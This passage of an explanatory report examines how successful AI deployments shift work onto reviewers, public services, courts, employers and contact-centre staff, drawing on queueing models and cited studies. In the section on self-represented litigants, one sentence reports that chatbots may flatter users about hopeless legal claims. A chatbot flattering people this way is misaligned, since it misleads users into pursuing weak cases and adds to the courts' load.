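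The arithmetic also applies to *residual work*, the cases an AI system leaves to people. Suppose staff used to handle the mixed stream, and the system now completes all the 4-minute tasks without a mistake. If nothing else changes, the wait for the remaining tasks falls from 23 minutes to 12. But a manager who sees that nine tasks in ten have gone may well halve the reviewer's hours, even though those tasks were only 45% of the work. Each remaining task would then take 88 minutes of elapsed time, and the mean wait would rise to about 105 minutes. A team should therefore ask about planned staff cuts as well as expected load.

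### The model's assumptions

Bartolucci and Vivo treat the staff as a single pool that handles one task at a time. If only senior staff can approve difficult cases, the calculation should use the seniors' hours, because the team can have spare capacity overall even when its senior staff have none. Bartolucci and Vivo also assume that tasks arrive independently at a steady average rate. Real work often arrives in bunches, as home-extension applications do in spring. A standard approximation for bunched arrivals suggests that doubling the variance of the gaps between them would raise the wait for 10-minute tasks from 20 minutes to about 40.

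The model also holds the arrival rate fixed, although people may send more requests once asking is easy. The results come from derivations and simulations with chosen numbers, not workplace measurements, so they show that the variance wedge can occur but not how often.

To use the formula, a team needs a log of the time people spend on each task, including time spent when the task comes back. The variance is the hardest part to estimate because it depends on rare, long cases, which a two-week log may miss. Work that comes back to a different office is also easy to miss. If the appeals inspectorate corrects the planning officers' mistakes, the officers' own log will understate how much staff time the AI tool requires.

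Bartolucci and Vivo model how thoroughly a reviewer should check drafts when every minute spent on one delays everything behind it. In their model, a reviewer who weighs delay against error sensibly will skip any draft whose risk of error is below θ/(κK), where θ (theta) is the penalty for delaying the queue, κ (kappa) is how quickly checking removes errors, and K is the penalty for an error that gets through. A longer queue raises θ, so more drafts go through unchecked. In one of their simulations, the threshold rose from 11% to 33% as risky drafts became more common, so scrutiny fell when it was needed more. An overloaded stage may therefore show a steady waiting time because its staff have kept up by checking less.

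### What happened when a software company doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set engineers the goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The main measure was merged pull requests per engineer per month. A *pull request* is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and much of its code was fairly new, so the gains are probably larger than most companies could expect.

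He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after that person started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. If one developer goes from 20 pull requests to 26 while comparable colleagues go from 20 to 22, the estimated effect of AI is roughly 4 of the extra 6. Economists call this a *staggered difference-in-differences* design because people start in different months. Comparing AI users with non-users would have been misleading, because the early adopters already produced far more than their colleagues. The estimates cover the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, including 113 with no recorded use of the two main tools.

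The method relies on the assumption that both groups would have followed the same trend without AI. Adopters' output was flat before they started using AI, which supports this, but the assumption would still fail if people tended to start in the same month they decided to work harder.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they began using AI and kept rising with use. He and colleagues' main estimate is that by April 2026 AI had increased output by a factor of 1.46, and developers who had used the tools for nine months had roughly doubled their output. Some other statistical methods gave a much smaller average effect, which in one case was not statistically significant. We can be fairly confident that AI raised output, but the size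 of the effect is uncertain.

Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. This looks much more like real success on the headline metric than like gaming, though nobody measured how useful the extra code was.

The reviewers then had to deal with it. Total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The way they reviewed also changed:

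| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The share in the last row stayed at about half while volume tripled, so the number of approvals without comment also tripled. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The share with no human review rose from 11% to 32%, which, with the growth in volume, implies roughly nine times as many changes a month without human review.

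These figures compare the whole company before and after, without the staggered comparison, so other changes may have contributed. The company also began to approve some changes automatically, and AI reviewers may have made some human comments unnecessary. The pattern fits Bartolucci and Vivo's prediction that busy reviewers check less, but it doesn't prove that their mechanism caused it.

Overall waiting times would have falsely reassured a manager. In data from He and colleagues, the time within which 90% of merged pull requests were finished rose to about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For those that received a written human comment, it rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114, and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company recovered its speed mostly by sending fewer changes through careful review. To detect this, a manager would have had to measure the wait separately for carefully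 reviewed changes and count those changes.

### Whether flat reverts mean no harm

The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo earlier changes, stayed flat or fell slightly. One would expect it to rise if less careful review had let through many bad changes. In a second check, He and colleagues looked at whether authors had to fix their AI-written changes soon after merging them. Fixes followed these changes more often than they followed other changes, but so did new features, by nearly the same margin. The authors were busier in general, with no clear sign of extra repairs.

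One explanation is that the lost review added little. A reviewer who approves a small, routine change without comment may catch nothing that an automated check would miss. If so, the company has saved a lot of expensive reviewer time with little downside.

These figures may not settle this. A flat share of a growing total still means more reverts. At the level of AI use in April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that each developer made 1.4 times as many reverts as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The harm to users depends on the number of faults, not their share of all changes. Bug fixes grew faster, to 2.6 times their earlier level, but the data can't show whether developers were clearing old faults or repairing new ones.

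A revert also requires somebody to notice the problem and decide to undo the change, when developers may instead fix it with a further change. Some faults, such as a security hole or code that is hard to maintain, may not become apparent for a year or more, but the follow-up check covered only 14 days. AI wrote about 90% of changes only near the end of the study. Review also teaches developers how their colleagues' code works, and they may lose some of that knowledge even if no changes are reverted.

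The evidence rules out a sudden collapse in quality, but not a slow decline. A company could learn more by having experienced developers properly review a random sample of silently approved changes, without telling them which ones AI wrote. It could also record how carefully someone had reviewed the code behind each production incident, for at least a year.

### Reviewers' accounts and other evidence

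Reviewers at a much larger company describe similar pressure. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a multinational software company. Of those who could compare, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22% said it had become easier. Reviewing less thoroughly than they would have liked had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%. The response rate was only 9%, and people under pressure may have been more likely to respond, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

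Poor code causes only some of the burden. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries, distinguishes whether a change is correct from whether it is easy to review. A correct change can still take a long time to review if nobody has explained its purpose, tested it in context or agreed to maintain it. The paper calls the work this leaves for reviewers "reviewability debt". The concept is useful when applying the success assumption. Even an AI system that writes faultless code can create this debt, because reviewers don't know the code is faultless and have to check it.

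Results on the number of review rounds differ. Rahman and colleagues cite Zhong and colleagues, who analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. At He and colleagues' company, the number of rounds was about the same, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer from first human review to merging. A team should probably measure this time as well as the number of rounds.

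The best-known survey of software delivery as a whole is *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) by DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud. Among the nearly 5,000 technology professionals who took part, those who had adopted AI more fully reported higher *throughput*, meaning that more changes reached users in a given time. They also reported higher *instability*, which combines the share of releases that need immediate repair with the share that are unplanned responses to incidents. A year earlier, DORA had also linked greater AI adoption to higher instability, but to lower throughput.

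DORA found no sign that AI adoption weakened the link between instability and bad outcomes such as burnout and poor product performance. It checked for this because some people argue that instability matters less when teams can repair faults quickly.

DORA's result is compatible with the flat reverts because a release can need urgent repair without anyone reverting a pull request, and He and colleagues had no incident data. DORA's measure is closer to what users experience, but its evidence is weaker because it comes from a single survey of self-reports and can't show that AI caused the instability. The survey also dates from mid-2025, when 61% of respondents never used AI agents that work largely unsupervised.

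The finding that AI brings 98% more pull requests and 91% longer reviews comes from Faros, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, though people often credit it to DORA. The figures may be right, but a planner who cites them should name the vendor and not count them as a second result from DORA.

Scientific research may have a similar problem at the testing stage. If AI helps scientists produce hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them, a backlog builds up, and research is limited by testing capacity rather than by the supply of ideas.

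Such a backlog of untested hypotheses would be less worrying than a queue of disabled residents, because waiting does not harm a hypothesis. Scientists with a longer list may choose better experiments. The strain would be more serious if laboratories had to test everything they received, or if the extra ideas became papers that peer reviewers had to read. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) raises the validation of AI-generated ideas and the survival of peer review as problems for science funders.

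### If AI does the reviewing too

AI could do the reviewing as well, and the software company had already gone a long way towards this. AI reviewers don't get tired, and a company can buy more of their time in minutes. If they become as good as careful human reviewers, most of the queue for human review could disappear.

So far, using AI for review has not been enough to remove the strain. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet respondents who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because people with too many reviews are the most likely to seek help. Limited adoption doesn't explain the result, since 82% of respondents had used AI for review.

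AI review also creates work, because people have to read its comments and decide which ones matter. Of the respondents, 53% said the comments were too long or complicated at least half the time. Respondents found it especially useful to have authors or AI tools check a change before it reached a human reviewer. This makes sense because the author can then deal with the comments, leaving fewer problems for the reviewer.

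Better models may solve much of this. A team should then redraw the map assuming the AI reviewer works perfectly, because a slow stage limits how much work reaches the stages after it. Suppose human reviewers pass at most 100 changes a day to testers, who can handle 110. If AI reviewers pass 150, the testers' backlog grows by 40 a day. If AI does the testing too, the bottleneck may move to the customer-support staff who must explain each new feature, or to customers who have to relearn the product every week.

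The company will also need to monitor the changes that still reach people. These may be fewer but harder, so just counting them will understate the workload, as it did with the 44-minute tasks. The company should count the changes that no person has read and make sure someone can still explain them when something goes wrong.

Finally, someone has to check the AI reviewer. If the same model, or a similar one, wrote the code, the reviewer may overlook the same faults, so its approval provides little reassurance. If human reviewers carefully examine a random sample of 300 changes that only AI has approved and find no serious faults, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such changes contain one. At a company that merges 2,000 such changes a month, that could still mean up to 20 with serious faults, so a company that cannot tolerate that many needs a larger sample.

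## Testing how people respond when a task becomes cheap

The queueing formulas take the number of arriving cases as given, but a successful AI system can change that number. Many people who could use a service don't because it takes too much work. That work also helps staff judge roughly how much a request matters, since someone who spends a weekend writing a complaint probably cares about it. Once AI does the writing, more people send requests, and staff can no longer use the effort behind a request to judge how much it matters.

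Researchers use the term *administrative burden* for the learning, effort and distress involved in dealing with an institution. Schmitz and colleagues point out that AI tools can reduce all three. A chatbot can explain the rules, work out whether somebody qualifies and fill in the forms. An agent that keeps track of a case can spare a sick person from explaining the illness again to every new official.

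### A model of who files

In the simplest model, a person files a claim if the expected gain outweighs the money, time and distress that filing takes. Suppose 10,000 people are eligible for a payment, and their expected gains are spread evenly from £0 to £500. If the burden of filing is equivalent to £400, only those who expect more than £400 will file, a fifth of them, or 2,000 people. If an AI assistant cuts the burden to £100, four-fifths will file, or 8,000 people. The office gets four times as many claims, although nobody's entitlement has changed.

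Everyone in this example is eligible, so none of the 6,000 extra claims is abusive. The original 2,000 claimants expected £450 on average and spent £400, so together they gained £100,000. The 8,000 claimants now expect £300 on average and spend £100, so together they gain £1.6 million. Taxpayers fund the payments, so this isn't a net gain to society, but benefiting claimants is presumably the scheme's purpose. The extra claims that strain the office also benefit claimants, so a team that counts extra claims should also count how many succeed.

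The expected gain from filing a claim is the chance of success multiplied by the amount at stake, so a high filing cost deters small claims as well as weak ones. If filing costs £400, someone certain of a £300 refund doesn't file, but someone with a 10% chance of £5,000 does. At £100, both file, and so does someone with a 5% chance of £3,000. The effort of filing was therefore never a reliable test of a claim's merit. The same form is also harder for some people than for others, and Schmitz and colleagues note that such obstacles most deter people who are poorer, less digitally skilled or otherwise vulnerable.

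The size of the surge depends on how many people stand to gain more than the new cost but less than the old one. If 8,000 people stood to gain less than £100 and 2,000 more than £400, the same cut in cost would bring in nobody new. People don't calculate as neatly as they do in the model, because stigma and habit matter too, but the model often describes whole populations fairly well. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%.

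Some people would otherwise pay a professional. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, include this option. A person has a legal claim worth v. A lawyer charges p and wins with probability π_L. Acting alone takes drafting effort worth d and wins with a lower probability, π_S. The person can also drop the matter. If AI removes a share a of the drafting effort, acting alone is the best choice when v lies between

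(1 − a)d / π_S and (p − (1 − a)d) / (π_L − π_S)

Suppose a lawyer charges £3,000 and wins 80% of the time, while a person acting alone does £1,000 worth of drafting and wins 40% of the time. Without AI, people act alone if their claims are worth between £2,500 and £5,000. If AI removes 80% of the drafting, the range widens to between £500 and £7,000. People with claims worth £500 to £2,500, who used to drop them, now bring new cases. People with claims worth £5,000 to £7,000 would have sued anyway, but now do so without a lawyer. The court therefore has to prepare for extra cases and for some existing cases to need more help from staff.

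### Surges in public services

Schmitz and colleagues looked for real surges of this kind, which they call *agentic flooding*. The term covers cases where AI tools increase the number or complexity of requests and so strain the service. Their definition of AI agents includes ordinary chatbots.

A language-model search of 13 areas of government in 12 countries produced 2,288 candidate services. A case stayed in the dataset only if AI could plausibly make requests easier to submit, there was evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. A human reviewer checked each case before including it. Eighty-four cases from 11 jurisdictions qualified, and in 58 of them officials themselves attributed the change to AI.

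People sent more requests in 50 of the 84 cases, longer or more complex ones in 76, and both in 42. Deborah Evans, who heads an association of British council lawyers, told the Guardian that complaints to councils used to be about two pages long and that most are now around ten times as long, according to Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026). If an officer reads a page in two minutes, 50 two-page complaints a week take 3 hours 20 minutes to read. The same number of 20-page complaints takes more than 33 hours.

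Other British figures are less dramatic. Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom of information requests in 2025–26, but this was only 5% above the previous peak. Single claimants filed 14,000 new employment tribunal claims between April and June 2026, 28% more than a year earlier. Media Drum World also reports that tribunals finished fewer cases in that period, so new claims only partly explain the backlog of 70,000. A rise in dismissals would also increase claims, even if nobody used chatbots.

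Some of the extra work comes from AI's errors and belongs in error testing. According to the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, AI-written complaints often cite fake laws and increasingly cause delays (Lipson, *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*). AI can also reduce the work. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* points out that AI can help vulnerable people put a complaint into words, which makes it easier for an agency to understand. A team should therefore measure how long staff spend on each request rather than assume that AI-written ones take longer.

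The dataset can't show that AI caused the surges. Schmitz and colleagues included a case only if somebody had already blamed AI, only 25 cases have figures over time, and some of the rises began before ChatGPT came out. Schmitz and colleagues argue that if AI weren't the cause, many officials in different countries would have had to make the same mistake independently. This argument has some merit, but the officials may not be independent, because they read similar news and AI is an obvious explanation for a bad year. Officials also notice long, legalistic text more easily than a short form that an agent has filled in, which may be why complexity appears more often than quantity in the data.

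### Questions to ask of a receiving system

Schmitz and colleagues also drew up a risk matrix of 13 factors. Some affect how likely a surge is, such as how good and available AI tools are, how much effort a request takes and how much it is worth. Others affect how bad a surge would be, such as whether the service can expand quickly, whether the law requires staff to process every request and how much each success costs later. They expect the highest near-term risk where a successful claim is valuable and difficulty has kept people away, as with courts and tax returns.

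The factors come largely from theory and earlier surges, and nobody has tested how well they predict new ones. They are still useful as questions to ask before launch. The table shows how they apply to the occupational therapists in the home-adaptation example, where requests rose from 80 to 130 a week.

| Question | Answer that suggests a surge | The therapists |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of the effort does the system remove? | The part that made people give up | The forms, which the assistant now helps complete |
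| How many people qualify but don't apply? | Many, or nobody knows | Nobody had counted them |
| What does a successful applicant gain? | Money or something valuable | Ramps and rails at the city's expense |
| Can people apply repeatedly or at any length? | Yes | No, a home usually needs one assessment |
| Must staff deal with every request? | Yes | Yes, every approved resident needs a visit |
| Does the budget assume that many people won't apply? | Yes | Yes, there are hours for 100 visits a week |
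| Can the service expand quickly? | No | No, it would have to recruit therapists |
| What work does each success create? | Skilled work or a large payment | Two hours of a therapist's time |

Nearly every answer suggests a surge, so the city could have foreseen the queue. The exception suggests the surge may not last, because some of the extra requests probably come from residents who gave up in earlier years and need only one assessment each. Once the therapists have seen them, requests may fall below 130 a week, so temporary staff might be enough.

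The question about budgets can reveal a problem outside the office that receives the forms. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, bases its benefit budgets on how many eligible people have claimed in the past. A tool that helped everyone claim what they were owed could cause a shortfall in those budgets, even if the department processed every claim on time.

Whether staff must deal with every request depends on the rules, which may give an AI-written request the same status as any other. The UK's Information Commissioner says this is the case for freedom of information requests. Eichler (2026) reports in *ICO issues guidance on AI-generated FOI requests* that staff have told the regulator such requests can need significant clarification. The duty to answer can therefore also bring extra correspondence.

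### Self-represented people in US federal courts

The most detailed evidence comes from American courts, where anyone may sue without a lawyer but few people used to manage it. Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions, in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*. For about two decades, roughly 11% of cases had a self-represented party. The share was still 11.4% in the fiscal year ending September 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of such cases grew from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490.

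Almost all the growth came from self-represented plaintiffs, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. This fits the filing model, because only plaintiffs choose whether to start a case. The rise was also largest in areas where people had often brought cases alone before, such as civil rights and foreclosure. It was barely visible in areas such as patents and product liability, where self-representation was rare and cases often need sustained expert work.

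Each case also generated more docket entries, which record every motion, reply, order and hearing. Self-represented cases averaged 16.9 entries in their first 180 days before ChatGPT and 23.3 by the second quarter of 2025, an increase of 38%. Total entries per court from these cases rose by 158% over the same period, which implies that the number of cases per court rose by about 87% (1.38 × 1.87 ≈ 2.58).

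In the courts, self-represented cases finish about as quickly as they did before the pandemic. That is encouraging, but docket records don't show how closely a judge has read each filing, and the software company's overall waiting times also looked good while its reviewers were checking less.

Shah and Levy also looked for AI text directly by running 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 through a commercial detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. With only 200 complaints, the true flagging rate in early 2026 could plausibly be from about 13% to 24%. The sample includes complaints that lawyers wrote and disproportionately few from self-represented people, so it doesn't measure how often people without lawyers use AI.

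*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), a parallel study of about 2.8 million filings, found similar results. The share of cases with a self-represented plaintiff rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT to 16.9% afterwards, and reached 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. Cohen-Sasson also scored 12,842 complaints on features associated with AI writing, such as even sentence lengths and certain words that AI tends to overuse. The share with high scores rose by 13.9 percentage points among freely drafted complaints, but by only 4.3 points among those on standard court forms, which leave less for AI to write.

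The flagged complaints cited more law, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of other freely drafted complaints from the same period. This gap may be consistent with Shah and Levy's finding that the mix of outcomes hardly changed, with dismissals at about 60% before and 63% after. Flagged complaints were only 406 of the 2,317 finished cases in Cohen-Sasson's comparison, so even if AI drafting caused the whole gap, it would raise the overall dismissal rate by only 1.3 percentage points. Many recent cases are also unfinished, and the slower ones may end differently.

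Cohen-Sasson suggests that cheaper drafting may attract weaker cases, and that chatbots may encourage people by agreeing with them. A chatbot that flatters a user about a hopeless claim is making an error, so error testing should cover such responses. But weaker cases could arrive even if every chatbot gave honest advice, because a small chance of success is worth pursuing when filing costs almost nothing.

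The additional cases also include more successes. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, settlements rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900, while dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. One new litigant, Nan Zhong, approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations but couldn't find one to represent him in suing four universities that had rejected his son. According to Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Zhong and his son used AI to bring the cases themselves and partly defeated one university's attempt to have the case against it dismissed. Such cases add to the court's work, but they also give a hearing to people who would not otherwise have had one.

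### Whether AI caused the rise in court cases

Shah and Levy argue that two decades of stability ended soon after capable chatbots appeared, and that the pattern is hard to explain without AI. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the rise. Everyone with an internet connection got access to the new models at the same time, so there was no comparison group without them.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations. Household debt has grown, and people who fall behind on their bills often end up in court without a lawyer. In 2025 the federal government also cut back its enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, which left people to bring their own cases. The response also argues that the detector may be inaccurate, because such tools can perform worse on types of text they haven't been tested on. The response wrongly assumes that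 all 1,600 sampled complaints came from self-represented people, but this error doesn't affect its point about the economy.

Hardship probably explains part of the increase. According to the response, self-represented filings rose 42% between 2008 and 2012. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts, who makes a similar argument in Law360 Pulse, puts the rise much lower, at nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013. In the 89 districts that Zhang and colleagues studied, the self-represented share stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022, so even a severe recession didn't change it much.

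Cohen-Sasson's figures on fee waivers also help test whether hardship explains the rise in filings. Courts can waive the filing fee for people who can't afford it. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, but total filings rose. Applied to average quarterly filings, these shares imply that cases with a waiver rose from about 1,750 to 2,300, and cases without one from about 2,400 to 4,100. Poorer plaintiffs are part of the surge, but most of it came from people without a waiver.

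Politics is harder to rule out. The enforcement cuts could explain some of the larger jump in 2025, but not the start of the rise, because the share had already reached 14.5% in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, before the new administration took office.

Zhang and colleagues provide the newest test. They compared ordinary cases with prisoners' petitions in the same districts, which helps to rule out causes within a court, such as a change in how clerks record cases. Relative to prisoners' petitions, the self-represented share in ordinary cases rose by 0.3 percentage points in 2023, 1.5 in 2024 and 6.6 in 2025. After allowing for an earlier upward trend, the 2025 figure is 5.7. The comparison is not ideal, because about 90% of prisoners' petitions were already self-represented and had little room to rise. It also can't rule out causes that mainly affect people outside prison,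 such as consumer debt, and Zhang and colleagues leave the cause open. (They work for a company that publishes legal-AI benchmarks, but the court results don't depend on those.)

More tellingly, they found that filings did not rise in California's small-claims courts. These courts don't allow lawyers, and starting a case takes a one-page form, so AI saves hardly any effort. If debt or anger were driving people to sue everywhere, we would expect some increase there too. The finding covers only one state and one kind of court, but together with the timing and the types of case affected, it makes it seem likely that easier drafting played a large role. How large is uncertain, so a planner shouldn't assume that a new drafting tool will raise self-representation by half just because the federal share rose by that much.

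### When a letter no longer signals effort

Easier writing also affects staff who choose between people. Suppose 100 people apply for a job and 20 of them would do it well. Before AI, 16 of the 20 able applicants and 8 of the other 80 wrote a letter that addressed the job in detail. An employer who picked at random from those 24 letters would choose an able person two times in three. If AI lets all 100 applicants send a detailed letter, the same method would find an able person only one time in five. Choosing well now takes more work, even though the employer has no more applications than before and every letter may be accurate and well written.

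The economist Michael Spence described this kind of signal in 1973. It works because able people can send it more easily, so they send it more often. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) tested the idea on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short coding jobs. Employers there receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, so a tailored letter was valuable information, as one of the researchers explains in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* Before chatbots, making a letter one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. After chatbots spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailored letters fell sharply, and the letters no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish the job successfully.

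Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which letters carry no information. Workers in the top fifth for ability were hired 19% less often than before, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The overall hiring rate fell by only 1.5%. They fitted the model to data from before chatbots, and employers in it have little besides letters to judge workers by.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found a different result with real employers. It studied the same website before and after the site gave some workers a button that writes a tailored letter. The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%, while the correlation between replies and workers' reputation scores, which summarise their past work on the site, rose by 22%. The study found no change in total hiring or wages over the following five months.

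The two results are compatible, because total hiring can stay the same while different people get the jobs. But Cui and colleagues' result suggests that newcomers may lose more than the simulation implies, because it is now harder for an able person with no work history to stand out with a good letter. However, letters were always a poor guide to the ability of people who work well but write badly, and the button improved their letters most.

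In the *Labor market signals* (2026) experiments, AI improved applicants' letters, especially the weaker ones, but did not increase interview invitations. The improvement was mostly in standard passages that recruiters cared little about. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves.

The same could happen wherever staff set priorities by how much effort people seem to have put into their requests. A caseworker in a member of parliament's office may have treated a long, detailed letter as a sign of an urgent problem. If half the emails now come from chatbots, as one caseworker told the Guardian, a complaint about bins may be as long and detailed as a letter from a desperate constituent. The office could ask about urgency directly, but people who learn what the questions are for can learn which answers get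 priority.

### When the other side answers in kind

When a deployment gives someone a better letter, claim or record, another party often has to pay or reply. That party can also use AI, or demand more proof. If both sides do more work and the result stays the same, the deployment has saved no one any time.

Court data offer a hint of how people respond when AI makes legal filings easier to write. In cases where every party had a lawyer, docket entries in the first 180 days rose 23%, from 18.2 per case to 22.5. This rise can't be a response to AI-written filings from people without lawyers, and Shah and Levy think lawyers are probably using AI too. They warn of a possible arms race, in which both sides file more without resolving more disputes, but the figures show only that filings have increased both in these cases and in cases where someone has no lawyer.

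Defending a claim can be expensive even when little is at stake. A start-up founder told the Guardian that an employment tribunal claim from a former employee, who was using AI, would cost the company about £30,000 in legal fees by the hearing. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports that Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, counted 49% more self-represented employment lawsuits in a year. The firm makes money from such cases, so its figure deserves some caution. Employers facing these costs have a strong reason to buy AI tools themselves or to settle claims they think are wrong.

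AI note-taking in medicine could lead to a similar exchange over bills. In an invented example, an insurer pays a clinic $100 for a simple visit and $150 for a complex one, and judges complexity from the doctor's notes. The clinic has 10,000 visits a year and bills 3,000 of them as complex. An AI note-taker then records everything the doctor does, including work the doctor used to leave out, and the clinic correctly bills 4,000 visits as complex, earning an extra $50,000 a year.

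The insurer notices the jump and asks for supporting records for every complex visit. If each request takes the clinic's billing staff 15 minutes, 4,000 requests take 1,000 hours. At $50 an hour, that costs $50,000 and cancels the gain. The headline metric looks excellent because the doctors type less and the notes are accurate, but the billing office has half a year's extra work for one person. The insurer might instead pay less for complex visits, which would also hurt clinics that never bought a note-taker.

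### A check for each response

To estimate how many more people will apply, a team can give the system to a random group of eligible people and compare their applications per 1,000 people with those of a group without it. The workload of the office that receives the applications is a poor guide, because a small pilot hardly changes it. If people with the system send 32 applications a month per 1,000 and people without it send 20, a full launch to 50,000 people would mean about 1,600 a month instead of 1,000. The team should repeat the count after six and twelve months, because people take time to adopt a tool. For example, the federal courts saw almost no change in the first year after ChatGPT was released.

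The team should also time how long staff take to handle about 50 requests from each group and record how many of the requests succeed. If applications rise by 60% and the success rate holds, the service is probably reaching people it used to miss. If nearly all the extra applications fail, the team should find out whether the tool is encouraging people with no case to apply.

The team can ask staff what makes them take an application seriously, then check whether that signal still identifies good applicants. Suppose that before AI, 80% of the people hired with better-than-average letters did the job well, compared with 60% of those with worse letters. If both figures are now 70%, the letter no longer helps predict who will do well, and the employer needs something else, such as a short paid trial. The team should compare how newcomers and established applicants do under any replacement, because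 some replacements, such as reputation scores, can shut newcomers out.

To predict how the other side will react, the team can list everyone who has to pay, reply or defend a decision when the system succeeds, and ask each of them what they would do if such cases doubled. An insurer may not answer frankly, so the team could ask someone who has worked for one to play its part in a rehearsal, using the same AI tools. After launch, the clinic should track the insurer's record requests per 100 claims, the hours staff spend answering them, and the income left after paying for those hours.

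## Testing what happens to the people whose work the system changes

A successful AI system also changes the jobs of the people who used to do the work. They may be left with harder cases and lose skills they no longer use, and beginners may lose the tasks they used to learn from. The harder cases arrive in the first weeks after launch. Skills probably take months to fade. A shortage of trained people can take years to appear, and by then nobody may connect it with the system.

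### When only the hard cases are left

Suppose a customer-service centre gets 1,000 contacts a day. Of these, 700 are simple, such as a change of address, and take 3 minutes each. The other 300, such as a disputed bill after a death in the family, take 13 minutes each. Staff spend 2,100 minutes a day on the simple contacts and 3,900 on the hard ones. If an AI system resolves all 700 simple contacts correctly, it removes 70% of the contacts but only 35% of the staff's handling time.

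A manager who sets staffing by the number of contacts might cut staff time by 70%, from 6,000 minutes a day to 1,800. But the remaining work takes 3,900 minutes a day, so the backlog grows by about 160 contacts a day. In practice a centre also needs some slack. If it used to have 7,500 minutes of staff time for 6,000 minutes of work, it now needs 4,875 to keep utilisation at 80%, which is again a cut of 35%.

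The share of the work that remains is the share of cases that remain multiplied by how long they take relative to the average case, which here is 0.3 × 13/6 = 0.65. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) uses the same accounting and adds that the remaining cases may take longer than they used to. If each hard contact takes 50% longer because an agent has to read the customer's exchange with the AI first, the 3,900 minutes become 5,850 and the saving almost disappears.

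The easy contacts also gave agents a rest. An agent who used to get seven easy contacts for every three hard ones now gets only hard ones. Steve Morrell, who runs the research firm ContactBabel, attributes burnout to emotional, urgent or complex calls and warns against reducing the idle time agents need to recover between them, according to Outsource Accelerator.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, provides the best evidence on what happens to cases that an AI passes to staff. When a person took over a chat that was beyond the AI's abilities, customers were about as satisfied, and about as likely to return with the same problem, as when a person had handled the whole chat, but these chats took extra time. Ratings fell most when software passed on a chat because the customer was already frustrated. Staff who stepped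 in earlier, on their own initiative, did better. Some of that frustration came from the AI's failures, so it belongs in error testing. A system that worked perfectly would pass on hard cases, such as disputed bills, at once, but staff would still have to resolve them.

Evidence on stress and staff turnover is much weaker. ICMI's *AI Took the Easy Calls. Now Your Best Agents Are Leaving*, a trade article, describes contact centres where automation is succeeding while agents report more stress and more of them leave. CXM's *31% of Contact Centre Agents Plan to Quit Within Six Months* reports a late-2025 survey of 1,000 agents, in which 61% also expected their jobs to become more complex or technical. The company behind the survey, Verint, sells AI for contact centres, and a single survey can't show whether AI has made more people want to leave. AI can also make hard work easier. In *Customer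 Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025), agents liked not having to remember addresses and customer details, but they had to correct what the assistant wrote, and the net effect on their stress was unclear.

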